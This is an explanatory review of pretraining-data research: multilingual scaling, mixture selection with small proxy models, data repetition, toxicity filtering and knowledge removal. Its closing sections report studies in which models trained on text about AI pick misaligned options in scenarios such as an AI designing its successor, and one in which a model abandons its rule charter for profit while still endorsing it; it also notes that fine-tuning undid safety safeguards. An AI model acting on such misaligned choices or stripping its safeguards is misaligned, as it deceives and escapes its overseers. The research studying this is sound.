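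To serve four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many training tokens. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and reads 20 billion tokens in each of 10 languages. A version for 40 languages would need 2.8 billion parameters and about 548 billion tokens, or 13.7 billion per language. Each language needs 32 percent less text, but total compute rises to 3.8 times the original. The formula behind these figures assumes that every language gets the same amount of text, and it does not account for repeated text, which would be unavoidable for many smaller languages.

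### Why another study found almost no curse

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (October 2025), Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. Some mixtures kept these languages in their natural proportions on the web, while others gave smaller languages a larger share.

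| Other languages | English loss, natural proportions | English loss, smaller languages boosted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

In natural proportions, 375 extra languages had no effect on English. English benchmark scores stayed within the margin of error too.

The way text was divided among languages explains much of the disagreement with *ATLAS*. The amount of text on the web varies greatly by language. Even among the 13 fairly large languages in another study, Russian had 46 times as many documents as Bengali. In natural proportions, the hundreds of smaller languages must have received very little of the 60 billion tokens, so the model had little extra to learn. *ATLAS* instead used equal amounts of text for all languages. When Foroutan and colleagues moved part of the way towards equal shares, the English loss rose by 0.03, and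 the average loss in the other languages rose by up to 0.1.

The effect of English on the other languages depends on whether it replaces their text or is added to it. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English above about 40 percent worsened the model's performance in the other languages. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added to that, English could make up 60 percent of the mix without harming performance in them. As with code, some of the apparent interference comes from cutting the existing text to make room for the new source.

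The two teams partly agree about which languages help. Foroutan and colleagues found that, for a group of Slavic languages, adding English helped as much as adding Russian until the added language made up more than half of the text. Beyond that, Russian was slightly better, and a combination of the two was best. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model focused on Chinese and English, found that Romance and Germanic languages harmed performance in those two languages less than some other families did. Its developers limited multilingual text to 4 percent of the corpus.

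### Limited capacity or poor text?

Researchers still disagree about what causes the curse. Foroutan and colleagues attribute it partly to limited capacity and partly to the poor quality of the text available for small languages. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, attributes it to faults in the data that developers can correct. The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language. Replacing the English half with better English text improved scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9 percent on average. Improving both halves raised the gain to 16.9 percent.

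This is good evidence that the quality of text in one language affects a model's performance in another, because only the data changed. But each model was trained on exactly two languages, so the experiment cannot show what happens as more are added.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the capacity explanation. Its models take images of text as input instead of tokens. The study kept the amount of text and compute for each language constant, so adding languages did not reduce training on the original four. Performance in those four still fell on all five benchmarks, and a larger model more than recovered the loss. Unlike in *ATLAS*, adding languages in a familiar script lowered performance as much as adding languages in new scripts, perhaps because pixel models have no token vocabulary for languages to share.

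However, the capacity a model needs may grow slowly as languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would require the same increase as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof concerns what an ideal model could do, and the models tested in the paper did get worse with more languages, by an amount that depended on the data, the compute and the evaluation method.

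## Can small experiments show which corpus or mixture will suit a large model?

Small experiments can usually tell a much better corpus from a much worse one. They are less reliable for fine choices, such as whether a mixture should be 10 or 20 percent code, because the answer can change with the learning rate, the number of passes over a scarce source and the size of the model. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each problem, but they tested none of them on a model that uses more than about 1.2 billion parameters per token.

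### What a proxy run assumes

Developers compare corpora with proxy runs, which train much smaller models of a similar design. Training the full model on each corpus and keeping the best would be the safest way to choose, but developers cannot afford it, as Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*. For the larger Olmo 3 model, comparing ten corpora this way would take about 10²⁵ operations in total.

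Small experiments take far less compute than large ones. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. One run with 1 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

A proxy run only has to rank the corpora correctly, not predict how good the large model will be. If a small model reaches a loss of 3.5 on corpus A and 3.6 on corpus B, the developer chooses A, and that choice is right as long as A also gives the large model a lower loss. But the ranking can change with model size and length of training. Raw web text, for example, can be the worst choice for a small model and the best for a larger one trained for long enough.

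Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

### Finding proportions by regression

A developer with ten finished corpora can rank them. Choosing the proportions of a mixture is harder because there are so many options. In steps of 10 percent, three sources allow 66 mixtures and 24 sources allow more than 92 million. Mixture regression avoids testing them all by training small models on a few mixtures and fitting a function that predicts how the others will perform.

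Suppose a developer has web pages, books and code, and trains six small models. These losses are invented.

| Mixture | Loss |
|---|---|
| Web only | 3.4 |
| Books only | 3.6 |
| Code only | 4.0 |
| Half web, half books | 3.3 |
| Half web, half code | 3.3 |
| Half books, half code | 3.6 |

The developer then fits a function of the three shares, w, b and c. A simple choice has one term for each source and one for each pair:

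loss = 3.4w + 3.6b + 4.0c − 0.8wb − 1.6wc − 0.8bc

The first three numbers are the losses on the single sources. The pair terms measure how much better a combination does than the average of its parts. Web and code average 3.7 separately but reach 3.3 together. At equal shares w × c is 0.25, so its coefficient must be −1.6 to lower the loss by that 0.4.

The last step is to find the shares that minimise the function. In this example, the best shares are 62.5 percent web, 12.5 percent books and 25 percent code, with a predicted loss of 3.24, which is lower than the loss in any of the six runs. The mixture includes code even though code was the worst source by itself.

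The best mixture may require more text from one source than is available. If the developer has only 10 billion tokens of code, plans to train on 400 billion tokens and allows at most four passes over any source, code can make up no more than 10 percent. Minimising the function under that limit leaves web at 62.5 percent, raises books to 27.5 percent and gives a loss of 3.26. Real projects have many more sources and noisier results, so they need more runs than this example.

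### From DoReMi to Olmix

DoReMi (2023), an early attempt to learn proportions from a small model, adjusted them while the model was training rather than using regression. It gave more weight to sources on which the small model was doing badly, then used the resulting mixture for a larger model.

RegMix introduced the approach shown in the toy example, but on a larger scale. Its main experiment used 17 sources from the Pile and 512 models with 1 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens (Mao and Du, 2026, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*). RegMix fitted decision trees to the results, predicted the loss for a large number of simulated mixtures, and picked the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

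Mao and Du refitted the RegMix data with a function like the one above. Several sources that looked weak on their own became useful in combination, especially with web text, so ranking sources one by one would have undervalued them. In simulations based on the same data, choosing the trial mixtures more carefully let them recover the ranking of the mixtures with about a quarter fewer runs.

By 2026 there were many such methods, each with its own function and number of runs, and few developers had explained their choices. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026; not the team that wrote the survey) tested the options one at a time in *Olmix*, while building Olmo 3. They divided DCLM's web text into 24 topics, used small models to propose mixtures, and checked many of the proposals by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

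Very small models were poor predictors of larger ones. The rank correlation with the 1-billion-parameter models was 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters and at least 0.89 for those with 15 million or more. Chen and colleagues looked at RegMix's public code and found that its "1-million-parameter" models have closer to 15 million parameters, so the weaker correlation at 1 million may not count against RegMix.

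The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of sources, whereas some earlier researchers had assumed it would grow with the square of that number. The team recommends at least 3 × (sources + 1) runs, which comes to 75 for 24 topics. If each run trained a 30-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, all 75 would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 7 percent of the compute for a single 1-billion-parameter run.

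Olmix fits a separate function for each of 52 tasks:

task loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m sources. The constants c and a₁ to aₘ differ from task to task. If the constant a for a source is negative, more text from that source helps with the task. The task loss is in bits per byte of the correct answer. Olmix then minimises the average loss over all the tasks.

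The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best one when the team trained larger models. An optimiser is likely to choose mixtures whose loss the fitted function underestimates. Adding a mild penalty for moving away from the sources' natural proportions gave better results.

The team also limited each source to four passes in the final step, as in the toy example. Applying the same limit to the trial mixtures made the result worse (0.786 bits per byte instead of 0.765), probably because the trial mixtures then covered too narrow a range.

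Developers keep adding and revising sources, and repeating the whole procedure each time is wasteful. Olmix can instead keep the relative proportions of unchanged sources. If the developer in the toy example adds mathematical text, the ratio of web to books to code can stay at 5 to 1 to 2, and only the share of mathematics has to be found. Over five updates that ended with 64 sources, this method needed 74 percent fewer small runs than starting again each time and kept 95 percent of the benefit. A version that also recomputed a few of the old proportions kept 98 percent. That version's mixture improved the average task result by 12 percent over natural proportions, and the model matched the final result of training with natural proportions in a third as many steps.

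The Allen Institute for AI used Olmix for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the published comparisons only cover models with up to 1 billion. Nobody trained the 32-billion-parameter model on a second mixture to check the choice based on the small runs.

### Mixtures with hundreds of groups

Stanford's Marin project applied the same idea to more and smaller groups of text. It divided 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. Held reports that the team trained just over 1,000 small models and fitted a regression that estimates benchmark performance from how often each group is sampled. That is well above the minimum of 603 runs under Olmix's rule. The team has published the data from these runs, so other researchers can test different functions on them.

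With this many groups, the choice of trial mixtures matters as much as their number. The usual method draws mixtures at random around the natural proportions. When there are hundreds of groups, most of these mixtures are nearly alike, so the small models' scores hardly differ.

In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) use extreme mixtures instead. They put the sources in random order and fill each to its maximum share until the mixture is complete. If the limits are 60 percent for web, 50 for books and 40 for code, the order code, web, books gives 40 percent code, 60 percent web and no books. The next run reverses the order, which gives 50 percent books, 50 percent web and no code. Comparing such runs shows clearly what each source contributes.

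With 24 groups, both ways of sampling allowed a good fit. With 288 groups, the usual sampling gave a rank correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual results, even with 1,024 runs. Sampling extreme mixtures gave a better fit with half as many runs, using only a weighted sum of the shares. The function fitted to extreme mixtures on models with 30 million parameters also predicted how mixtures would rank for models with 60 and 100 million, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, compared with at most 0.42 for the function based on the usual sampling.

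Baniecki and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the chosen mixtures of the 288 groups. Accuracy was on average 11 percent higher than with the best rival method. They also tested 4-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens divided into 40 groups, and reported relative gains of 46 percent on a programming test and 14 percent on school mathematics. A low correlation between small and large models may therefore come from badly chosen trial mixtures, even when the true ranking is stable.

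### How often the ranking stays the same

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) provide the best direct evidence that rankings of corpora carry over from small models to large ones, in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes on ten sets of text, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by automatic selection methods. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train.

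Agreement between small and large models was strong for C4, the Pile, HellaSwag and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), but weaker for SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions. On those two tests, it became poor when the small models had 40 million parameters. Small models that answered HellaSwag questions no better than chance were still informative, because their losses tracked those of the large models.

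These ten sets are probably easier to rank than the options a developer usually faces. Wikipedia and a general web crawl differ greatly, while two candidate mixtures may differ only by a few percentage points of code. *DataDecide* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to a developer's problem because it compares 25 corpora that differ in source, filtering and deduplication. In about 80 percent of pairs, the corpus that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, so a developer who makes many such choices will still get some of them wrong.

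Selecting individual documents seems to need larger proxies than ranking whole corpora. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate which documents would help with SQuAD and LAMBADA, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the selected text. Every selection was much better than a random one, but the benefit started to shrink when the proxies' compute fell to a quarter of the large model's.

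### Learning rates that reverse a ranking

Researchers usually train every proxy model with the same settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair comparison would instead use the best settings for each corpus, because the developer of the large model will tune the settings to suit the chosen corpus.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on DCLM and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of duplicates. At one common learning rate, ordinary DCLM gave the better model. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version was better, both in loss and in average accuracy on five benchmarks. Each result held across three random seeds, so a team that tried only one rate would have been confident in its answer, even though the ranking depended on the rate.

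Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single update:

improvement ≈ η · a − η² · b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how much an update on the corpus also helps on the test text, and b measures how much the update overshoots. Suppose corpus A has a = 5 and b = 10, and corpus B has a = 4 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, A improves the model by 0.40 and B by 0.38. At 0.2, the order reverses, with A improving it by 0.60 and B by 0.72.

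The second term almost disappears when the learning rate η is very small, so the proposed remedy is to train the proxies at a rate 30 to 300 times lower than usual, even though this makes them worse models. Many corpora ranked differently on the small GPT-2 than on a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model when the proxy was trained at the usual rate. With the lower rate, the rank correlation between the two models across 23 corpora and mixtures rose above 0.95.

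The proof covers only random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, and the experiments stop at 1 billion parameters. The ranking also depends on the choice of test text, because at a very low learning rate a corpus ranks highly mainly when it and the test text are similar as the model represents them. A developer who chooses the test text badly will get a ranking that is very stable but wrong.

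Lourie and colleagues independently found that small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. They trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result. The share rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, they could not see the usual smooth relationship between size and loss. With 256 combinations, the relationship was clear even among models with 4 to 34 million parameters.

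This helps researchers who compare model designs, since the smallest models take little enough compute to tune this thoroughly. But Lourie and colleagues say that their method does not extend to comparing corpora. It assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that this holds only while the training text stays the same. Measuring loss on the answers to tasks, as Olmix does, avoids part of this problem, but most mixture studies do not tune the settings for each mixture.

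### Repetition that differs between small and large runs

A scarce source repeats more often in a long run than in a short one. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and plans to make it 10 percent of a 10-billion-token run. The model will read that text ten times. A trial run with the same proportions but a sixteenth as many tokens will use only about 60 percent of the text, and the model will read that portion once. The trial therefore doesn't show the harm from repetition, and it makes a large share of the scarce source look better than it would be in the full run.

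Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show in *Repetition Mismatch* that this can ruin a small experiment. They mixed web text with about 120 million tokens of either Wikipedia articles or biomedical abstracts to find the mixture that gave the lowest loss on the scarce source. Their remedy is to shrink the scarce source in proportion to the run, which an earlier team had done without studying the effect. In the example above, the trial would use only 6.25 million tokens of the excellent text, so the model would train on that text ten times, as in the full run.

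The table shows how far the best mixture in a short trial was from the best mixture in the full run when Wikipedia articles were the scarce source. Each trial used about a sixteenth as many tokens as the full run.

| Parameters | Error of the ordinary trial | Error with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 points | 55 points |
| 124 million | 65 points | 20 points |
| 345 million | 75 points | 10 points |
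| 757 million | 75 points | 5 points |
| 1.17 billion | 85 points | 10 points |

The errors are measured in percentage points of the mixture, so the ordinary trial's error for the largest model was close to the maximum possible. The remedy helped every model except the smallest, which it made worse. Results with biomedical text followed the same pattern.

Extrapolating from ordinary trials of two lengths also worked well, with an error of 9 points for the largest model. But this takes 19 percent of the full run's tokens for each mixture, compared with 6 percent for the single trial. When the mixture included both scarce sources, trials of two lengths with matched repetition were enough to find the best proportions for the 757-million-parameter model.

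Zhou and colleagues shortened the training but kept the model the same size. Their results therefore do not show that, with matched repetition, developers could use a 30-million-parameter model to choose a mixture for a billion-parameter one, which is what most of them want from a proxy run.

### Proportions that shift with model size

Even with well-chosen settings and matched repetition, a small model may need a different mixture from a large one. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, attribute this to how a model divides its limited capacity among kinds of text. They trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from small to large lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium did, and the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much. Relative to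 the first increase in size, the second therefore helped knowledge much more than mathematics, which fits the earlier finding that larger models are better at remembering rare facts.

Li's team takes the difference as evidence that the larger models gave a different share of their capacity to each subject. It could also mean that loss falls with size at different rates for the two subjects. Either way, the best mixture for a small model need not be the best for a large one.

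Their formula includes model size for this reason:

loss = C + Σ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ)

M is the model's size, and sᵢ is the share of the mixture that belongs to subject i. The other letters are fitted constants. Each subject has its own β, so the subjects' terms shrink at different rates as the model grows. In an example with invented constants, two subjects have equal terms for a small model, which therefore does best with half of each. If both values of α are 1 and the values of β are 0.1 and 0.4, a model 100 times larger does best with two thirds of the first subject and one third of the second. A formula that treats size and mixture separately would give equal shares for both models.

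Li and colleagues also fitted functions that convert losses on many sets of test text into accuracy on 14 benchmarks. They advise doing most of the runs at the smallest and largest trial sizes, because this gave the most accurate predictions for a given amount of compute.

They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million act on each token, and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The search took half as much compute as earlier methods, and benchmark results were up to 3 percent better. The 55-billion-parameter model is the largest in any of these tests of a remedy, but it is only about eight times the size of the largest trial model. The experiments also concern mid-training, a later stage in which developers use more mathematics, code and other specialised text, so the best proportions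 for the main stage might behave differently. The derivation assumes that the shares vary only mildly between mixtures, so the law is least trustworthy for a mixture unlike those in the trials.

### How often to repeat a scarce source

Olmix allows up to four passes over each source, a limit based on experiments that repeated the whole corpus. In a mixture, only the scarce part repeats, while the rest is new text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that the model can then benefit from many more passes over the scarce part.

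The researchers trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. Most of the published results concern a limited amount of German mixed with unlimited English, but the researchers also tested French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and high-quality web pages. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Whether a model began to overfit depended on the number of passes, regardless of which mixture produced them.

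This explains why a share that works in a small run can be far too high in a large one. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5 percent for the model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 percent for the one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as much text, so both shares come to roughly 20 passes over the German text. At 9.5 percent, the larger model would have made about 100 passes.

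The proposed law counts the value of the text as follows:

effective text = (1 − h) · T + τ · G · (1 + ρ)

T is the total number of training tokens, h is the scarce source's share of them, and G is the number of unique tokens in that source. The constant τ is the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one. The value of the repeats, ρ, levels off as the number of passes grows, in the same way as in the 2023 formula for repeated text. The first part of the sum never levels off, because the ordinary text is always new. The predicted loss falls as the effective text increases, with a small penalty for a large h.

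When Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each training run, it explained 95 percent of the variation in loss in the second half for German and 71 percent for high-quality web text. When they fitted it to smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's loss, it explained only 65 percent of the variation for German, compared with 59 percent for a formula that treats repeated tokens as new.

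A typical mixture chosen by the law still wasted 26 percent of the training tokens, meaning that the best mixture would have reached the same loss with 26 percent fewer. In the worst tenth of cases, the law's choice wasted at least 76 percent. A typical mixture chosen without accounting for repetition wasted 88 percent.

In experiments with two scarce sources, the loss was nearly the same over a wide range of passes per source. Choosing the number of passes separately for each source, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for scientific papers, worked better than any mixture in which their shares were proportional to their sizes. These experiments used only the 101-million-parameter model.

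Sedova's team chose the mixture whose model best predicted the scarce kind of text, while Olmix aims for a good average over 52 tasks, so the studies do not prove that Olmix's limit of four passes is too strict. Twenty passes over a German corpus may suit a developer who mainly wants good German but be too many for one who wants German to be one skill among dozens.

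## How does harmful text in the corpus change a model's behaviour?

Toxic text makes a model write more toxic text, but it also teaches the model to recognise toxicity, so removing it makes the model worse at recognising it. Removing text about a dangerous technical subject works better, and it leaves models with up to 7 billion parameters largely ignorant of that subject. The way AIs behave in the corpus also affects the choices a model makes when asked how an AI should act.

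The evidence differs for knowledge and propensity. Knowledge is what a model can state, such as how a virus spreads, while propensity is what it tends to do, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can know many insults and rarely use them. Developers filter out knowledge to make the model unable to answer. Changing a propensity usually takes more than filtering, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to decline it.

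### Filtering toxic text

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites an earlier count in which 4.3 percent of the documents used to train GPT-2 had a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The scores come from Perspective API, an automatic tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and similar content.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used the same tool to filter C4. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the remaining text, then fine-tuned them to answer questions.

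| Documents removed | Text left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The models trained on a corpus with its *least* toxic documents removed were the best at identifying it.

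Longpre and colleagues suggest that the lower question-answering scores may simply come from having less text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that left only 46 percent of C4 raised the average by 0.7. Toxicity filters also seem to remove good writing. Documents with high toxicity scores were longer and scored higher for quality than the rest, and books were the most toxic part of the Pile and among the best written. The filters also make mistakes. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), removing toxic text has marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities.

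*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) controls for the amount of text, though only in very small models. Removing the 3.4 percent of sentences that were toxic or hateful made the models less biased and slightly worse at their tasks. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. In these models, the loss of performance therefore came from having less text, and the extra reduction in bias came from removing toxic sentences in particular.

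### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Most people use models that developers have adjusted after pretraining, so a model's toxicity after those adjustments matters more than its toxicity before them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to the pretraining data. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, roughly 20 billion tokens, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent, and they trained two models for each share.

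They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table shows toxicity on a test called ToxiGen, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, which indicates how much each method damages the model.

| Adjustment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
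|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any adjustment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. With each adjustment, it was less toxic, although the difference after ordinary fine-tuning was under 2 points. Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan increased to 10 percent, then rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the C4 model.

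Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the C4 model, so the fair comparison is at equal loss. The 4chan model still has a clear advantage on ToxiGen, where weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the C4 model, with far less damage. The advantage nearly disappears on Real Toxicity Prompts. Medium steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity score to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering reduced the C4 model's to 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

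Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They measure the overlap like this:

entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medicine. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from medicine, which damages what the model writes about medicine. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is much smaller. The hypothesis is that a concept that is rare in the corpus gets a direction that overlaps heavily with others, and that more examples reduce the overlap.

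In a toy network that stored 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as they became more common. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 4chan made up 25 percent of the corpus. This shows that toxicity became easier to detect inside the model, but not that it overlapped less with other concepts. The 4chan models also trained on more text in total. A model trained on C4 plus an equal amount of polite forum posts would show whether the toxicity itself mattered.

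### Compliance with harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found something similar for compliance with harmful requests. They rated web pages for safety and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. All the models then had safety training, followed by a little fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effect of safety training. The table shows how often each model complied after this fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds to the row above it.

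| Pretraining text | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus risky pages rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. However, most of the improvement in the lower rows came from adding refusals and moral lessons, which teach the tested behaviour fairly directly, so those rows are better evidence for adding good examples than for keeping harmful text.

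Exposure to bad examples in pretraining can also make a model's later behaviour worse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models trained on artificial tasks, each with a good and a bad version. The more bad versions a model had seen in pretraining, the more its behaviour on other tasks deteriorated when it was later trained to do one task badly.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

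In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on areas of biology that people could misuse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They flagged documents using a list of technical terms. In one version, they then used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the text for the last stage of training, and kept them. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the corpus. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

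The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for dangerous information. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this set, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, which scores each answer separately without showing the model the options. Their scores on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology did not fall.

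The filtered models' lack of knowledge also lasted through further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not very much text in absolute terms. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give the models the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining. But a filtered model could still use information that someone put in its prompt, and no combination of defences withstood every attack.

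Adding documents with deliberately false information about the subject worked no better than filtering alone. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because the documents made the models more familiar with its vocabulary.

Filtering out whole documents loses useful text whenever an otherwise harmless page contains one bad paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

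The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. The smallest model took roughly a 900th as much compute as the largest, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated from the trained models. Other tests also suggest that filtering reduced medical ability, though. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly lower than the unfiltered model in biology, and about the same in other subjects.

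Further training could restore the medical ability, but this took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge after pretraining. With document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much. In larger models, undoing any of these protections took less training relative to the amount of pretraining.

### Text about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model that reads them becomes more likely to act that way itself. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each:

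- one on ordinary text
- one on text without the 9 percent of documents that a word list flagged as being about AI or about hostile non-human minds
- one on ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents in which an AI behaves badly
- one on ordinary text plus about 1 percent documents in which an AI behaves well

The test has 4,174 scenarios, such as an AI designing its own successor. Each has one aligned choice, in which the AI does what its developers intend, and one misaligned choice. The machine-written documents covered only the scenarios in the first column of the table.

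| Model | Misaligned answers, covered scenarios | Misaligned answers, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference either way. The model trained on good examples had a strong preference, which carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. But one language model wrote all the questions in the same format, so the second column is not a very demanding test of generalisation.

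The difference lasted through the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time and the one trained on good examples 9 percent. The model trained on bad examples also chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary text, which resembles the 4chan result. Adding about a tenth as many good examples, only at the very end of pretraining, worked nearly as well. The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. With good examples throughout training, some scores fell much further, for example from 85 to 74 on school science questions.

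To explain why adding good examples did more than removing bad ones, Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents the AI considers the misaligned option, then rejects it and explains why. The filtered model had been trained on almost no text, good or bad, about AIs in such situations, so it had little to base a choice on. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, combining the filter with the good examples worked about as well as using the good examples alone. The comparison also favoured adding, because each covered scenario had about 2,800 documents written specifically for it, while the removed text had no special connection to the test.

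Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect of such documents can be fragile. They took existing models with 12 to 110 billion parameters and trained them further on documents about an AI that assigns ships to trade routes and follows a charter of rules, even when breaking them would be more profitable. Then they fine-tuned the models on examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter as before when asked.

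The models also learned more from examples than from descriptions. When a rule never came up in fine-tuning, they followed it less often if the earlier documents only described it than if the documents also showed an AI applying it.

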